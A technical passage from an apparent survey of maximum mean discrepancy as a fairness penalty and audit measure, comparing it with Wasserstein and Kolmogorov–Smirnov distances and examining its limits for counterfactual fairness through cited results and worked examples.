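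They first predicted high incomes in the Adult data, with sex as the attribute and batches of 256. Without a penalty, accuracy was 84.5% and the gap was 12 percentage points. An older penalty on the correlation between predictions and group could not reduce the gap below 2 points, and accuracy had fallen to about 65% by then. With MMD, the gap fell below 1 point while accuracy stayed over 83%. They suggest that the correlation penalty matches only the mean and variance of the two groups' predictions. But for a two-valued attribute, zero correlation guarantees only equal means.

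Gaussian and Laplace kernels performed similarly. The best bandwidths were close to the standard deviation of the predictions, and much smaller ones reduced accuracy sharply.

Prost and colleagues also tested the method on two production systems. In a classifier, the protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD. In a recommender system, the correlation penalty reduced a gap in ranking accuracy by 60%, and MMD reduced the remaining gap by 65%. Neither change noticeably affected overall performance.

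*Toward Fairness via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Regularization on Logits Space* (Chung, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the penalty to logits in image classifiers. It splits each batch by group and true label and compares groups with the same label, so it targets equalized odds. The paper compares this method with others, including *Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition* (2021), which uses MMD to match a network's internal features in each group to those of a previously trained network. The table shows the gap in equalized odds, in percentage points, followed by accuracy.

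| Task and sensitive attribute | No penalty | MMD on features | MMD on logits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Attractive", by sex | 23.7 / 82.6% | 7.4 / 78.0% | 2.5 / 80.8% |
| "Attractive", by age | 20.7 / 79.9% | 14.9 / 80.0% | 11.2 / 79.1% |
| "Big nose", by sex | 21.4 / 84.7% | 7.3 / 78.0% | 0.5 / 82.4% |
| Age group, by sex | 13.5 / 90.5% | 10.9 / 90.3% | 3.2 / 88.5% |

The penalty on logits gave the smallest gap in every row, though not always the best accuracy. Chung and colleagues took the feature method's results in the first three rows from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of the advantage. The experiment doesn't show which approach is better for demographic parity.

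### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares several penalties by their effect on the parity gap. The penalty it proposes uses the same three average similarities as MMD but takes the logarithm of each, so it measures the angle between the mean embeddings rather than the distance. The table shows accuracy, then the gap in percentage points, averaged over ten splits of the data.

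| Penalty | Adult, by sex | COMPAS, by race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6% / 16.5 | 67.0% / 17.2 |
| Difference in average predictions | 82.4% / 1.3 | 65.0% / 8.7 |
| MMD between representations | 81.9% / 2.5 | 64.4% / 4.4 |
| HSIC between predictions and group | 82.9% / 2.7 | 64.5% / 2.2 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.3% / 2.4 | 65.6% / 1.8 |

All the penalties greatly reduced the demographic parity gap, but their ranking varied by dataset. On the Adult data, the MMD penalty also roughly doubled the gap in equality of opportunity, so a designer who cares about both criteria should measure both.

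Shkabrii and colleagues compared methods on photographs of faces and on the Adult data, with sex as the attribute. For each method, they chose the settings with the smallest rate gap among those that kept at least 95% of the unconstrained predictor's performance. One competing method was DiffMCDP, which penalises the rate gap at the worst threshold (Jin, Li and Feng, 2024, *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers*). The table gives the rate gap in percentage points, first at the usual threshold and then at the worst one.

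| Method | Photographs | Adult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 52.8 / 53.4 | 19.4 / 36.6 |
| MMD-B-Fair | 37.1 / 37.8 | 3.7 / 15.0 |
| HSIC on predictions | 23.9 / 27.0 | 1.9 / 11.2 |
| DiffMCDP | 20.4 / 22.3 | 3.0 / 11.0 |
| FairSplit | 18.3 / 19.6 | 1.0 / 19.8 |

FairSplit had the smallest rate gap on the Adult data, but at another threshold its gap was almost 20 points. MMD-B-Fair did worst of the four methods on the photographs, and its rate gap had a standard deviation of 13 points between runs. When 30% of the group labels were missing, FairSplit's gap on the photographs rose to 28.0 points, and when 30% were wrong, its advantage disappeared.

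Both comparisons come from papers that propose a competing method. Both also apply MMD to representations, so they don't show how well an MMD penalty on predictions would work.

A penalty can also have no effect. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) re-examined a method for making a model of images and text fairer, including versions with Gaussian and Laplacian MMD. Even with large penalty weights, the distances between groups did not differ significantly from those of models trained without the penalty. A designer should therefore measure the distance again after training.

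### Wasserstein distance, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and local disparity

For a single score, other distances are easier to interpret than MMD. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest rate gap at any threshold. The simplest Wasserstein distance is the average score gap between people at the same rank in the two groups, in the score's own units. For scores between 0 and 1, it equals the average rate gap over all thresholds. *Sublinear Algorithms for Wasserstein and Total Variation Distances* (2025) uses this distance for parity audits, including one example with 416,625 records.

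Suppose a predictor recommends salaries that are normally distributed in both groups, with mean $50,000 and standard deviation $10,000. The table shows what happens if some or all members of one group then receive more.

| Change in one group | Wasserstein | KS | MMD, *σ* = $10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone receives $5,000 more | $5,000 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| A random 5% receive $100,000 more | $5,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
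| A random 5% receive $200,000 more | $10,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The Wasserstein distance depends on how far the top salaries move, while KS and MMD barely change once those salaries are far from the rest. A squared version of the Wasserstein distance emphasises the tails even more. Its square root is $5,000 in the first row but about $18,000 in the second. *Constrained Reweighting of Distributions* (Chakraborty, Bhattacharya and Pati, 2024) uses this squared version to enforce parity.

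Jin and colleagues show that predictors can rank differently by average gap and by worst-case gap. On the Adult data, one predictor had an average gap of 0.066 and a worst-case gap of 0.240. Another had a slightly larger average gap, 0.072, but a worst-case gap of 0.136. The second is safer if nobody knows which threshold users will choose.

KS can overstate a difference when many scores bunch together. In another of their examples, KS was 0.118 because so many predictions lay near 0.02. Their measure, maximal local disparity, replaces the gap at each threshold with the smallest gap within a distance *ε* of it and takes the largest of these values. With *ε* = 0 it equals KS. A larger *ε* leaves out gaps that a small change in threshold would remove, but the auditor has to choose *ε*, much as they would choose a bandwidth.

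The measures sometimes rank the gaps between groups in the same order. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compared income predictions between racial groups. The Wasserstein distance was 0.256 between Asian and Other, 0.209 between White and Other, and 0.143 between Other and Black, and the KS values were in the same order.

KS and Wasserstein distance are better headline figures than MMD for auditing a single score. Computing them takes little more than sorting the scores, while the usual MMD estimate compares every pair. KS also stays the same if the auditor converts probabilities to logits, whereas the other two change. MMD is more useful in training, because KS has to be smoothed before an algorithm can minimise it. MMD also extends directly to outputs with many dimensions, which give no single ranking of people.

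### When a small MMD is misleading

MMD has no natural unit, and papers define "bandwidth" differently. Prost and colleagues leave out the factor of 2 in the Gaussian formula, so their value of 0.1 corresponds to *σ* ≈ 0.07 in the usual notation. Reporting the uniform shift that would produce the same MMD can make a result easier to understand. In the salary example, an MMD of 0.22 is equivalent to a shift of $5,000.

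Two groups' pass rates at a particular threshold can differ greatly even when the MMD between their scores is small. If everyone in one group scores 69.9 and everyone in the other scores 70.1, MMD is only 0.02 with *σ* = 10. But with a pass mark of 70, everyone in the first group fails and everyone in the second passes. KS is 1 in this case, which is another reason to report it.

A non-significant test does not prove parity either. With 50 people in each group and true approval rates of 50% and 30%, a test at the 5% level detects the difference only about half the time. If an audit of that size observed rates of 50% and 40%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −9 to +29 percentage points. To establish approximate parity, the auditor needs a test with a tolerance, such as the one Zhou, Peng and colleagues propose.

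Parity on the training data may also fail to carry over to new people. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained predictors on the COMPAS data with and without fairness penalties. Every predictor had a larger parity gap on new data than in training, especially when there were few training records. Some penalties doubled the difference between the two gaps. Laakom and colleagues also derived an upper bound on this difference, which is lowest when the groups are equally large. With 1,000 records, other things being equal, the bound is about five times as high for groups of 950 and 50 as for two groups of 500.

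These results assume that the new people come from the same population. If a school starts recruiting in another region, the mix of applicants may change more in one group than in the other, and the same predictor can then violate parity. To help fairness hold under such shifts, *How Robust is Your Fairness?* (2022) uses an ordinary fairness penalty and also uses MMD to match the curvature of the training loss between groups. A school can't anticipate every change in its applicants, so it should repeat the audit on each new intake with the same kernel and bandwidth.

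## Using MMD to measure counterfactual fairness

MMD can compare any two lists of predictions, so what a score near zero means depends on which predictions went into it. Papers on counterfactual fairness use MMD for three different comparisons and do not always make clear which one they report:

- A group comparison uses the actual predictions for the people in each group. It measures demographic parity and needs no causal model.
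- A population comparison uses the predictions that everyone would receive if *A* were 0, and those that everyone would receive if *A* were 1. It measures interventional parity.
- An individual comparison uses the predictions that one person would receive in each group, and gives every person a separate score. Only this comparison matches the definition of counterfactual fairness.

### Four people whose predictions swap

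Suppose we know the true causal model, and a predictor gives four people these scores:

| Person | Group | Actual prediction | Prediction in the other group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Cat | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Dan | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Each group has one actual prediction of 0.2 and one of 0.8, so the group comparison gives an MMD of 0, using the biased estimate here and below. The four predictions would be 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 if everyone were in group 0, and 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 if everyone were in group 1. Both lists contain two of each value, so the population comparison also gives 0. Comparing the four actual predictions with the four in the last column gives 0 as well.

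Yet every person's prediction changes by 0.6. In the individual comparison, each list contains a single value, and MMD² is 2 − 2*k*(0.2, 0.8). With a Gaussian kernel and *σ* = 0.2, the similarity is exp(−4.5) ≈ 0.011, so MMD² is about 1.98 for each person, out of a maximum of 2.

Kusner and colleagues warned in 2017 about injustices like these, which cancel each other out. Pooling the predictions discards the information about who received which one, and the resulting distributions are identical. A characteristic kernel doesn't help, because it only detects differences between distributions.

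The population score can never exceed the average of the individual scores. For each person, take the mean embedding of their predictions in group 1 and subtract the one for group 0. Averaging these differences over everyone gives the difference between the two population embeddings. Differences in opposite directions cancel, so

population MMD² ≤ average individual MMD².

If the causal model is right, a large population score therefore proves counterfactual unfairness, apart from sampling error. A small one doesn't prove fairness.

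The next table compares the swapped predictions with two other cases, for groups of equal size and *σ* = 0.2. One is the earlier lender that approves only northerners, who make up 70% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. The other is a predictor that outputs the person's group label.

| Predictor | Group MMD² | Population MMD² | Average individual MMD² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swapped predictions | 0 | 0 | 1.98 |
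| Approve northerners | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Output the label *A* | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The group and population scores agree whenever *A* is exogenous. They differ for the lender because family origin influences both group and region.

A population comparison has to set everyone's *A* to the same value. Comparing predictions before and after switching each person to the other group does not measure the same thing. For the predictor that outputs *A*, half of the predictions are 0 and half are 1 both before and after the switch, so the MMD is 0 even though every prediction changes. The MMD is also 0 for any other predictor if *A* is exogenous and the groups are equally large, because the switch only exchanges the two groups' distributions.

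### Generating the counterfactual predictions

Population and individual comparisons need predictions for circumstances that never occurred. When the data has many features, researchers often generate counterfactual records with a network like the Variational Fair Autoencoder. Its encoder infers *U* from a person's record, and its decoder produces the counterfactual record from *U* and the changed value of *A*. The researcher then gives this record to the predictor.

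This works only if the inferred *U* contains no information about *A*. Otherwise the decoder's output can depend on the group information in *U* instead of the changed value of *A*. The counterfactual record then stays close to the actual one, which makes almost any predictor look fair. A common remedy is an MMD penalty on *U*. A paper can therefore use MMD to build its counterfactuals without using it to measure the fairness of predictions.

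In *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness*, Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2020) replaced the MMD penalty with an adversary, a third network trained to predict *A* from *U* while the encoder is trained to prevent this. They tested both approaches on 5,000 simulated car insurance customers with five hidden traits, such as aggressiveness, and with age as the sensitive attribute. On a scale from 0 (independent) to 1, the dependence between *U* and *A* was 0.97 without any constraint, 0.66 and 0.57 with two kinds of MMD penalty, and 0.42 with the adversary.

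Grari and colleagues simulated the customers, so they knew the true counterfactuals and could score each predictor on both the inferred and the true ones. The score is the average squared difference between a person's actual and counterfactual logits. One predictor, trained on counterfactuals from the MMD method, scored 0.089 on inferred counterfactuals but 0.156 on true ones. The inferred counterfactuals understated the unfairness in all six such comparisons for yes/no outcomes. The fairest predictor scored 0.0001 on inferred counterfactuals and 0.0014 on true ones, though its accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 99.5% for an unconstrained predictor. These scores are not MMDs, but an MMD computed from the same inferred records would contain the same errors.

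A wrong arrow in the causal graph can hide unfairness completely. Ma, Zhang and Guo (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, give an example in which race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects which car a person buys. With each variable expressed as a number, the equations are

education = *A* + *U* + noise
salary = education + noise
car = salary + noise

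Suppose an employer predicts salary as *w*₁ · education + *w*₂ · car + *w*₃ · *A*. Changing *A* from 0 to 1 raises education, salary and car by 1 each, so the prediction changes by *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃. An analyst who wrongly thinks the car influences the salary would leave the car unchanged and calculate a change of *w*₁ + *w*₃. An analyst who overlooks the effect of race on education would calculate only *w*₃.

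With the formula education + car − *A*, everyone's prediction really changes by 1, which gives an individual MMD² of 0.79 with *σ* = 1. The analyst who reversed the arrow between salary and car would report exactly 0. More data would not correct this, because the error is in the records the analyst generates.

Even a correct causal graph may not determine the individual score. In Silva's example, where the predictor subtracts each group's average, the average individual MMD² with *σ* = 1 is 0 if *ρ* = 1, 0.22 if *ρ* = 0.5 and 0.42 if *ρ* = 0. However, *ρ* cannot be determined from any data. The population score is 0 in all three cases.

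### A group comparison in education

Kim and Kim (2025) compared three kinds of predictor in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*. The "unfair" one uses the sensitive attribute, the unaware one leaves it out, and the counterfactual one follows Kusner and colleagues' method. The table shows the MMD that Kim and Kim reported for each.

| Predicted outcome | Sensitive attribute | Unfair | Unaware | Counterfactual |
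| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law school grades | Race, gender | 0.8658 | 0.4140 | 0.1277 |
| Open University results | Disability | 0.0708 | 0.0324 | 0.0317 |
| Mathematics grades in Portugal | Gender | 0.3396 | 0.1917 | 0.0538 |
| Portuguese-language grades in Portugal | Gender | 0.4322 | 0.2839 | 0.1205 |

They present these figures as measurements of counterfactual fairness, but the scores are most likely group comparisons. In their methods, they describe MMD as measuring the difference between "prediction distributions for sensitive attributes". They discuss the results as distances between subgroups of students, and their plots show the predictions for each actual group. They mention using causal models to sample counterfactual records, but never describe using those records to compute MMD.

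On this reading, the fall in MMD from 0.8658 to 0.1277 in the law school data (20,798 students) is evidence that the predictor came closer to demographic parity. It doesn't show that any student would have received the same prediction in another group, because the swapped predictions would have had an MMD of 0.

The remaining 0.1277 doesn't prove counterfactual unfairness either. The data include only enrolled students, so race and gender may not be exogenous, and the predictor relies on an estimate of each student's knowledge. Kim and Kim also give no kernel, bandwidth or *p*-value, so it is hard to judge how large the difference is.

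For the other three datasets, Kim and Kim used only features that the sensitive attribute doesn't affect, according to causal graphs that an algorithm estimated from the data. In the Open University data, the counterfactual predictor differs from the unaware one only by leaving out the student's highest level of education, which explains their similar scores. The estimated effect of disability on education was −0.14, and Kim and Kim ignored effects smaller than 0.1 in magnitude. With a cut-off of 0.15, the two predictors would have been identical.

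In the graph for the mathematics data, gender affects study time and therefore earlier grades, so the counterfactual predictor could not use those grades. The squared error of linear regression rose from 4.13 to 17.43. Part of the fall in MMD may reflect this loss of information, since a predictor with little information about students tends to give them all similar predictions.

### Population comparisons with a partly known graph

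Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, use MMD explicitly for a population comparison. Their method works even if the direction of some connections in the causal graph is unknown:

1. Learn the graph and add any arrows that experts already know.
2. Fit a probability distribution for each variable given its parents, treating variables joined by undirected connections as a single cluster.
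3. Set *A* to one value and generate a new set of records. Do the same for the other value.
4. Train a predictor to minimise its error plus *λ* times the discrepancy between its predictions for the two sets, measured by MMD.

The records in the two sets are not matched as counterfactual versions of each other, so the comparison cannot be made for individuals. Zuo and colleagues state that their method does not extend to counterfactual fairness. It does not require inferring a person's *U*, but it does assume that there are no hidden common causes and no selection bias. If the direction of a connection to *A* is unknown, they average the unfairness over the possible directions.

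The method can also allow some effects of *A*. For example, a construction company may consider strength a legitimate criterion even though gender affects it. The comparison then sets strength to the same value in both sets of records.

The experiments tested the method on random graphs of four sizes, from 5 variables with 8 arrows to 30 variables with 60 arrows. Each size had ten graphs, with 1,000 observations per graph, and unfairness was measured on records from the true equations. A predictor that used only definite non-descendants of *A* had an MMD near zero but much larger errors than an unconstrained predictor. With some values of *λ*, the new method was about as fair as the non-descendant predictor and about as accurate as the unconstrained one.

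Zuo and colleagues' test on Portuguese mathematics grades had only 19 generated records for one sex and 20 for the other. With samples this small, the biased estimate of MMD² averages about 0.04 (an MMD of about 0.2) even when both samples come from the same normal distribution and *σ* equals its standard deviation. They acknowledge that the measurement may be inaccurate and also report the results on the training data. For loan defaults, they compared only the average predictions at ages 23 and 30, which tests mean parity under the two interventions.

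### CLAIRE and wrong causal models

Ma and colleagues used MMD in 2023 to evaluate CLAIRE, a method for training fair predictors without a given causal model. CLAIRE trains an autoencoder and uses it to generate counterfactual records. One version uses an MMD penalty to keep information about *A* out of the variables the autoencoder infers, and the other uses an adversary. CLAIRE then trains a predictor whose internal representation of each person should match that of the person's counterfactual records. A further penalty discourages reliance on features whose relationship with the outcome varies between groups.

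The method still needs causal assumptions. Ma and colleagues assume that nothing causes *A*, and that the outcome has the same relationship with its direct causes in every group.

CLAIRE's training compares people with their own counterfactuals, but its evaluation appears to compare populations. Ma and colleagues used a causal model that they treated as true to generate predictions for each value of *A*. They then calculated the MMD between each pair of prediction sets and averaged the results. The table shows their results for 20,412 law students, with race as the attribute.

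| Predictor | Error | MMD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same prediction for everyone | 0.952 | 0 |
| Full | 0.896 | 259.7 |
| Unaware | 0.909 | 39.1 |
| Kusner and colleagues' method | 0.932 | 4.31 |
| Russell and colleagues' method | 0.929 | 4.33 |
| CLAIRE with MMD penalty | 0.909 | 4.30 |
| CLAIRE with adversary | 0.910 | 4.29 |

CLAIRE was about as accurate as the unaware predictor, and its MMD was roughly a ninth as large. It was more accurate than the two older methods but only negligibly fairer. The MMD values can only be compared within this experiment. They are too large for a Gaussian kernel, with which MMD² cannot exceed 2, so the paper must use a different kernel or scale, but it doesn't explain which. The experiment treated Kusner and colleagues' level 2 model as the true one, so the fairness results also depend on that model.

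Ma and colleagues then gave the older methods wrong causal models. They simulated four groups that made up 50%, 40%, 5% and 5% of the population. In the first test, the wrong model treated a consequence of the outcome as one of its causes, like the car in the salary example.

| Method | Model used in training | Error | MMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kusner and colleagues | True | 1.34 | 8.42 |
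| Kusner and colleagues | Wrong | 1.30 | 10.11 |
| Russell and colleagues | True | 1.32 | 8.48 |
| Russell and colleagues | Wrong | 1.29 | 10.94 |
| CLAIRE with adversary | None | 1.31 | 7.49 |

Using the wrong causal model raised MMD by 20% for one method and 29% for the other. Both methods also became slightly more accurate because they could use a feature that the true model ruled out, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show that a causal model is right.

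In the second test, the wrong model left out the effect of *A* on one feature. This effect was weak in the two large groups and much stronger in the small ones. With Kusner and colleagues' method, the error raised the MMD by 10% between the two large groups' settings and by 17% between the largest group's setting and a small group's.

In both tests, Ma and colleagues used the wrong model only for training and calculated every score with the true equations. The tests therefore show that a wrong model can make a predictor less fair, but not what an auditor who believed the same wrong model would measure. In the salary example, that auditor would find no unfairness.

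### A test that keeps the other features fixed

*Testing for Causal Fairness* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes a hypothesis test called CF-CLOT. The paper defines fairness for individual records, but the test pools a predictor's outputs before and after a change to the sensitive attribute. The change usually removes the attribute or replaces it with noise, and all other features stay the same.

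The test is closest to a population comparison, but like a label swap, it measures only the direct influence of the attribute as an input, so the unfair prediction in the car insurance example would pass. The swapped predictions could also pass, because the swaps can't be seen once the predictions are pooled.

CF-CLOT uses the same rescaled distance, between 0 and 1, as Zhou, Peng and colleagues. A predictor counts as unfair under the test only if the distance exceeds a tolerance *ε* by more than sampling error would explain. Fu and colleagues suggest a tolerance of 0 for highly sensitive issues such as race, up to 0.1 for gender, and more than 0.1 for age.

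These tolerances are very generous for yes/no decisions. If the rates of positive decisions before and after the change are equally far above and below 50%, and *g* is the gap between them, the rescaled distance is at most

2*g*² / (3 − *g*²).

A tolerance of 0.1 therefore allows rates of 69% and 31%, and a tolerance of 0.3 allows 81% and 19%. Fu and colleagues mention that a gap of 5 percentage points is acceptable in some recruitment. Enforcing that limit would require a tolerance of at most 0.0017.

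The researchers ran the test on three types of neural network, using data on school grades, obesity and student dropout, and then excluded the attributes it found unfair. With tolerances of 0 and 0.1, the results resembled those from excluding every sensitive attribute. With a tolerance of 0.3, they mostly resembled the results from keeping them all, as expected with such a loose limit. The researchers also applied the test to photographs of faces and to 32,581 loan records. None of these experiments compared the test's results with known individual counterfactuals, so they can't show how often it misses counterfactual unfairness.

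### MMD within each person

Kher and colleagues propose a score that does make the individual comparison. For each person, their method works as follows:

1. Draw several values of *U* that fit the person's record.
2. Use them to regenerate the features with the person's own value of *A*, and list the resulting predictions.
3. Do the same with another value of *A* and new draws of *U*.
4. Calculate MMD² between the two lists.

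The final score is the average over people and over the alternative values of *A*. For the swapped predictions, it would be 1.98 with the Gaussian kernel used above. (Kher and colleagues use a different characteristic kernel, the inverse multiquadric.)

MMD can detect differences that comparing averages misses when a person has several possible counterfactuals. Suppose someone receives a prediction of 0.5 and would have received either 0.1 or 0.9 in the other group, with equal probability. The average is still 0.5, but MMD² is 1.23 with *σ* = 0.2. Kher and colleagues criticise earlier work, including work by Grari's group, for comparing only averages. But the measure in the 2020 paper by Grari and colleagues squares each difference before averaging. Applied directly to the predictions in this example, it would also detect the change, giving a value of 0.16.

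If the model gives each person only one counterfactual prediction, MMD adds nothing to the plain difference between the two predictions, which is easier to interpret. MMD also hardly distinguishes between large changes. With *σ* = 0.2, a change of 0.6 gives 1.98 and a change of 0.9 gives 2.00.

The score also depends on how well the method infers *U*. With perfect inference, step 2 would reproduce the person's actual record every time. If the method ignored the record and drew *U* from the whole population, both lists would describe the population rather than the individual, and the swapped predictions would again score close to 0. An auditor can partly check for this by measuring how closely the records from step 2 match the actual ones.

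The number of draws matters too, because the score uses the biased estimate. With five draws in each list and an average similarity of 0.5 between draws, someone whose two distributions are identical would still score 0.2 on average. More draws would reduce this bias, and the unbiased estimate would remove it.

Kher and colleagues used the score as a training penalty on 5,000 simulated insurance records and on real crime data, with 1,794 communities for training and 200 for testing. They compared it with the penalty from Grari's group, using their own counterfactual generator for both. Their plot shows a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness for their penalty, but they give no table of scores. They measured fairness with the same MMD score that their penalty minimises, which favours their method. Because both penalties used the same generator, the comparison does not test whether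 the generated counterfactuals are accurate.

An average over people can still hide serious unfairness to a few. With *σ* = 0.2, the average MMD² is about 0.02 whether predictions change by 0.6 for only 1% of people or by slightly less than 0.03 for everyone. An auditor should therefore also report the share of people with a large individual score, much as Russell and colleagues limit the share of people whose prediction may change by more than *ε*.
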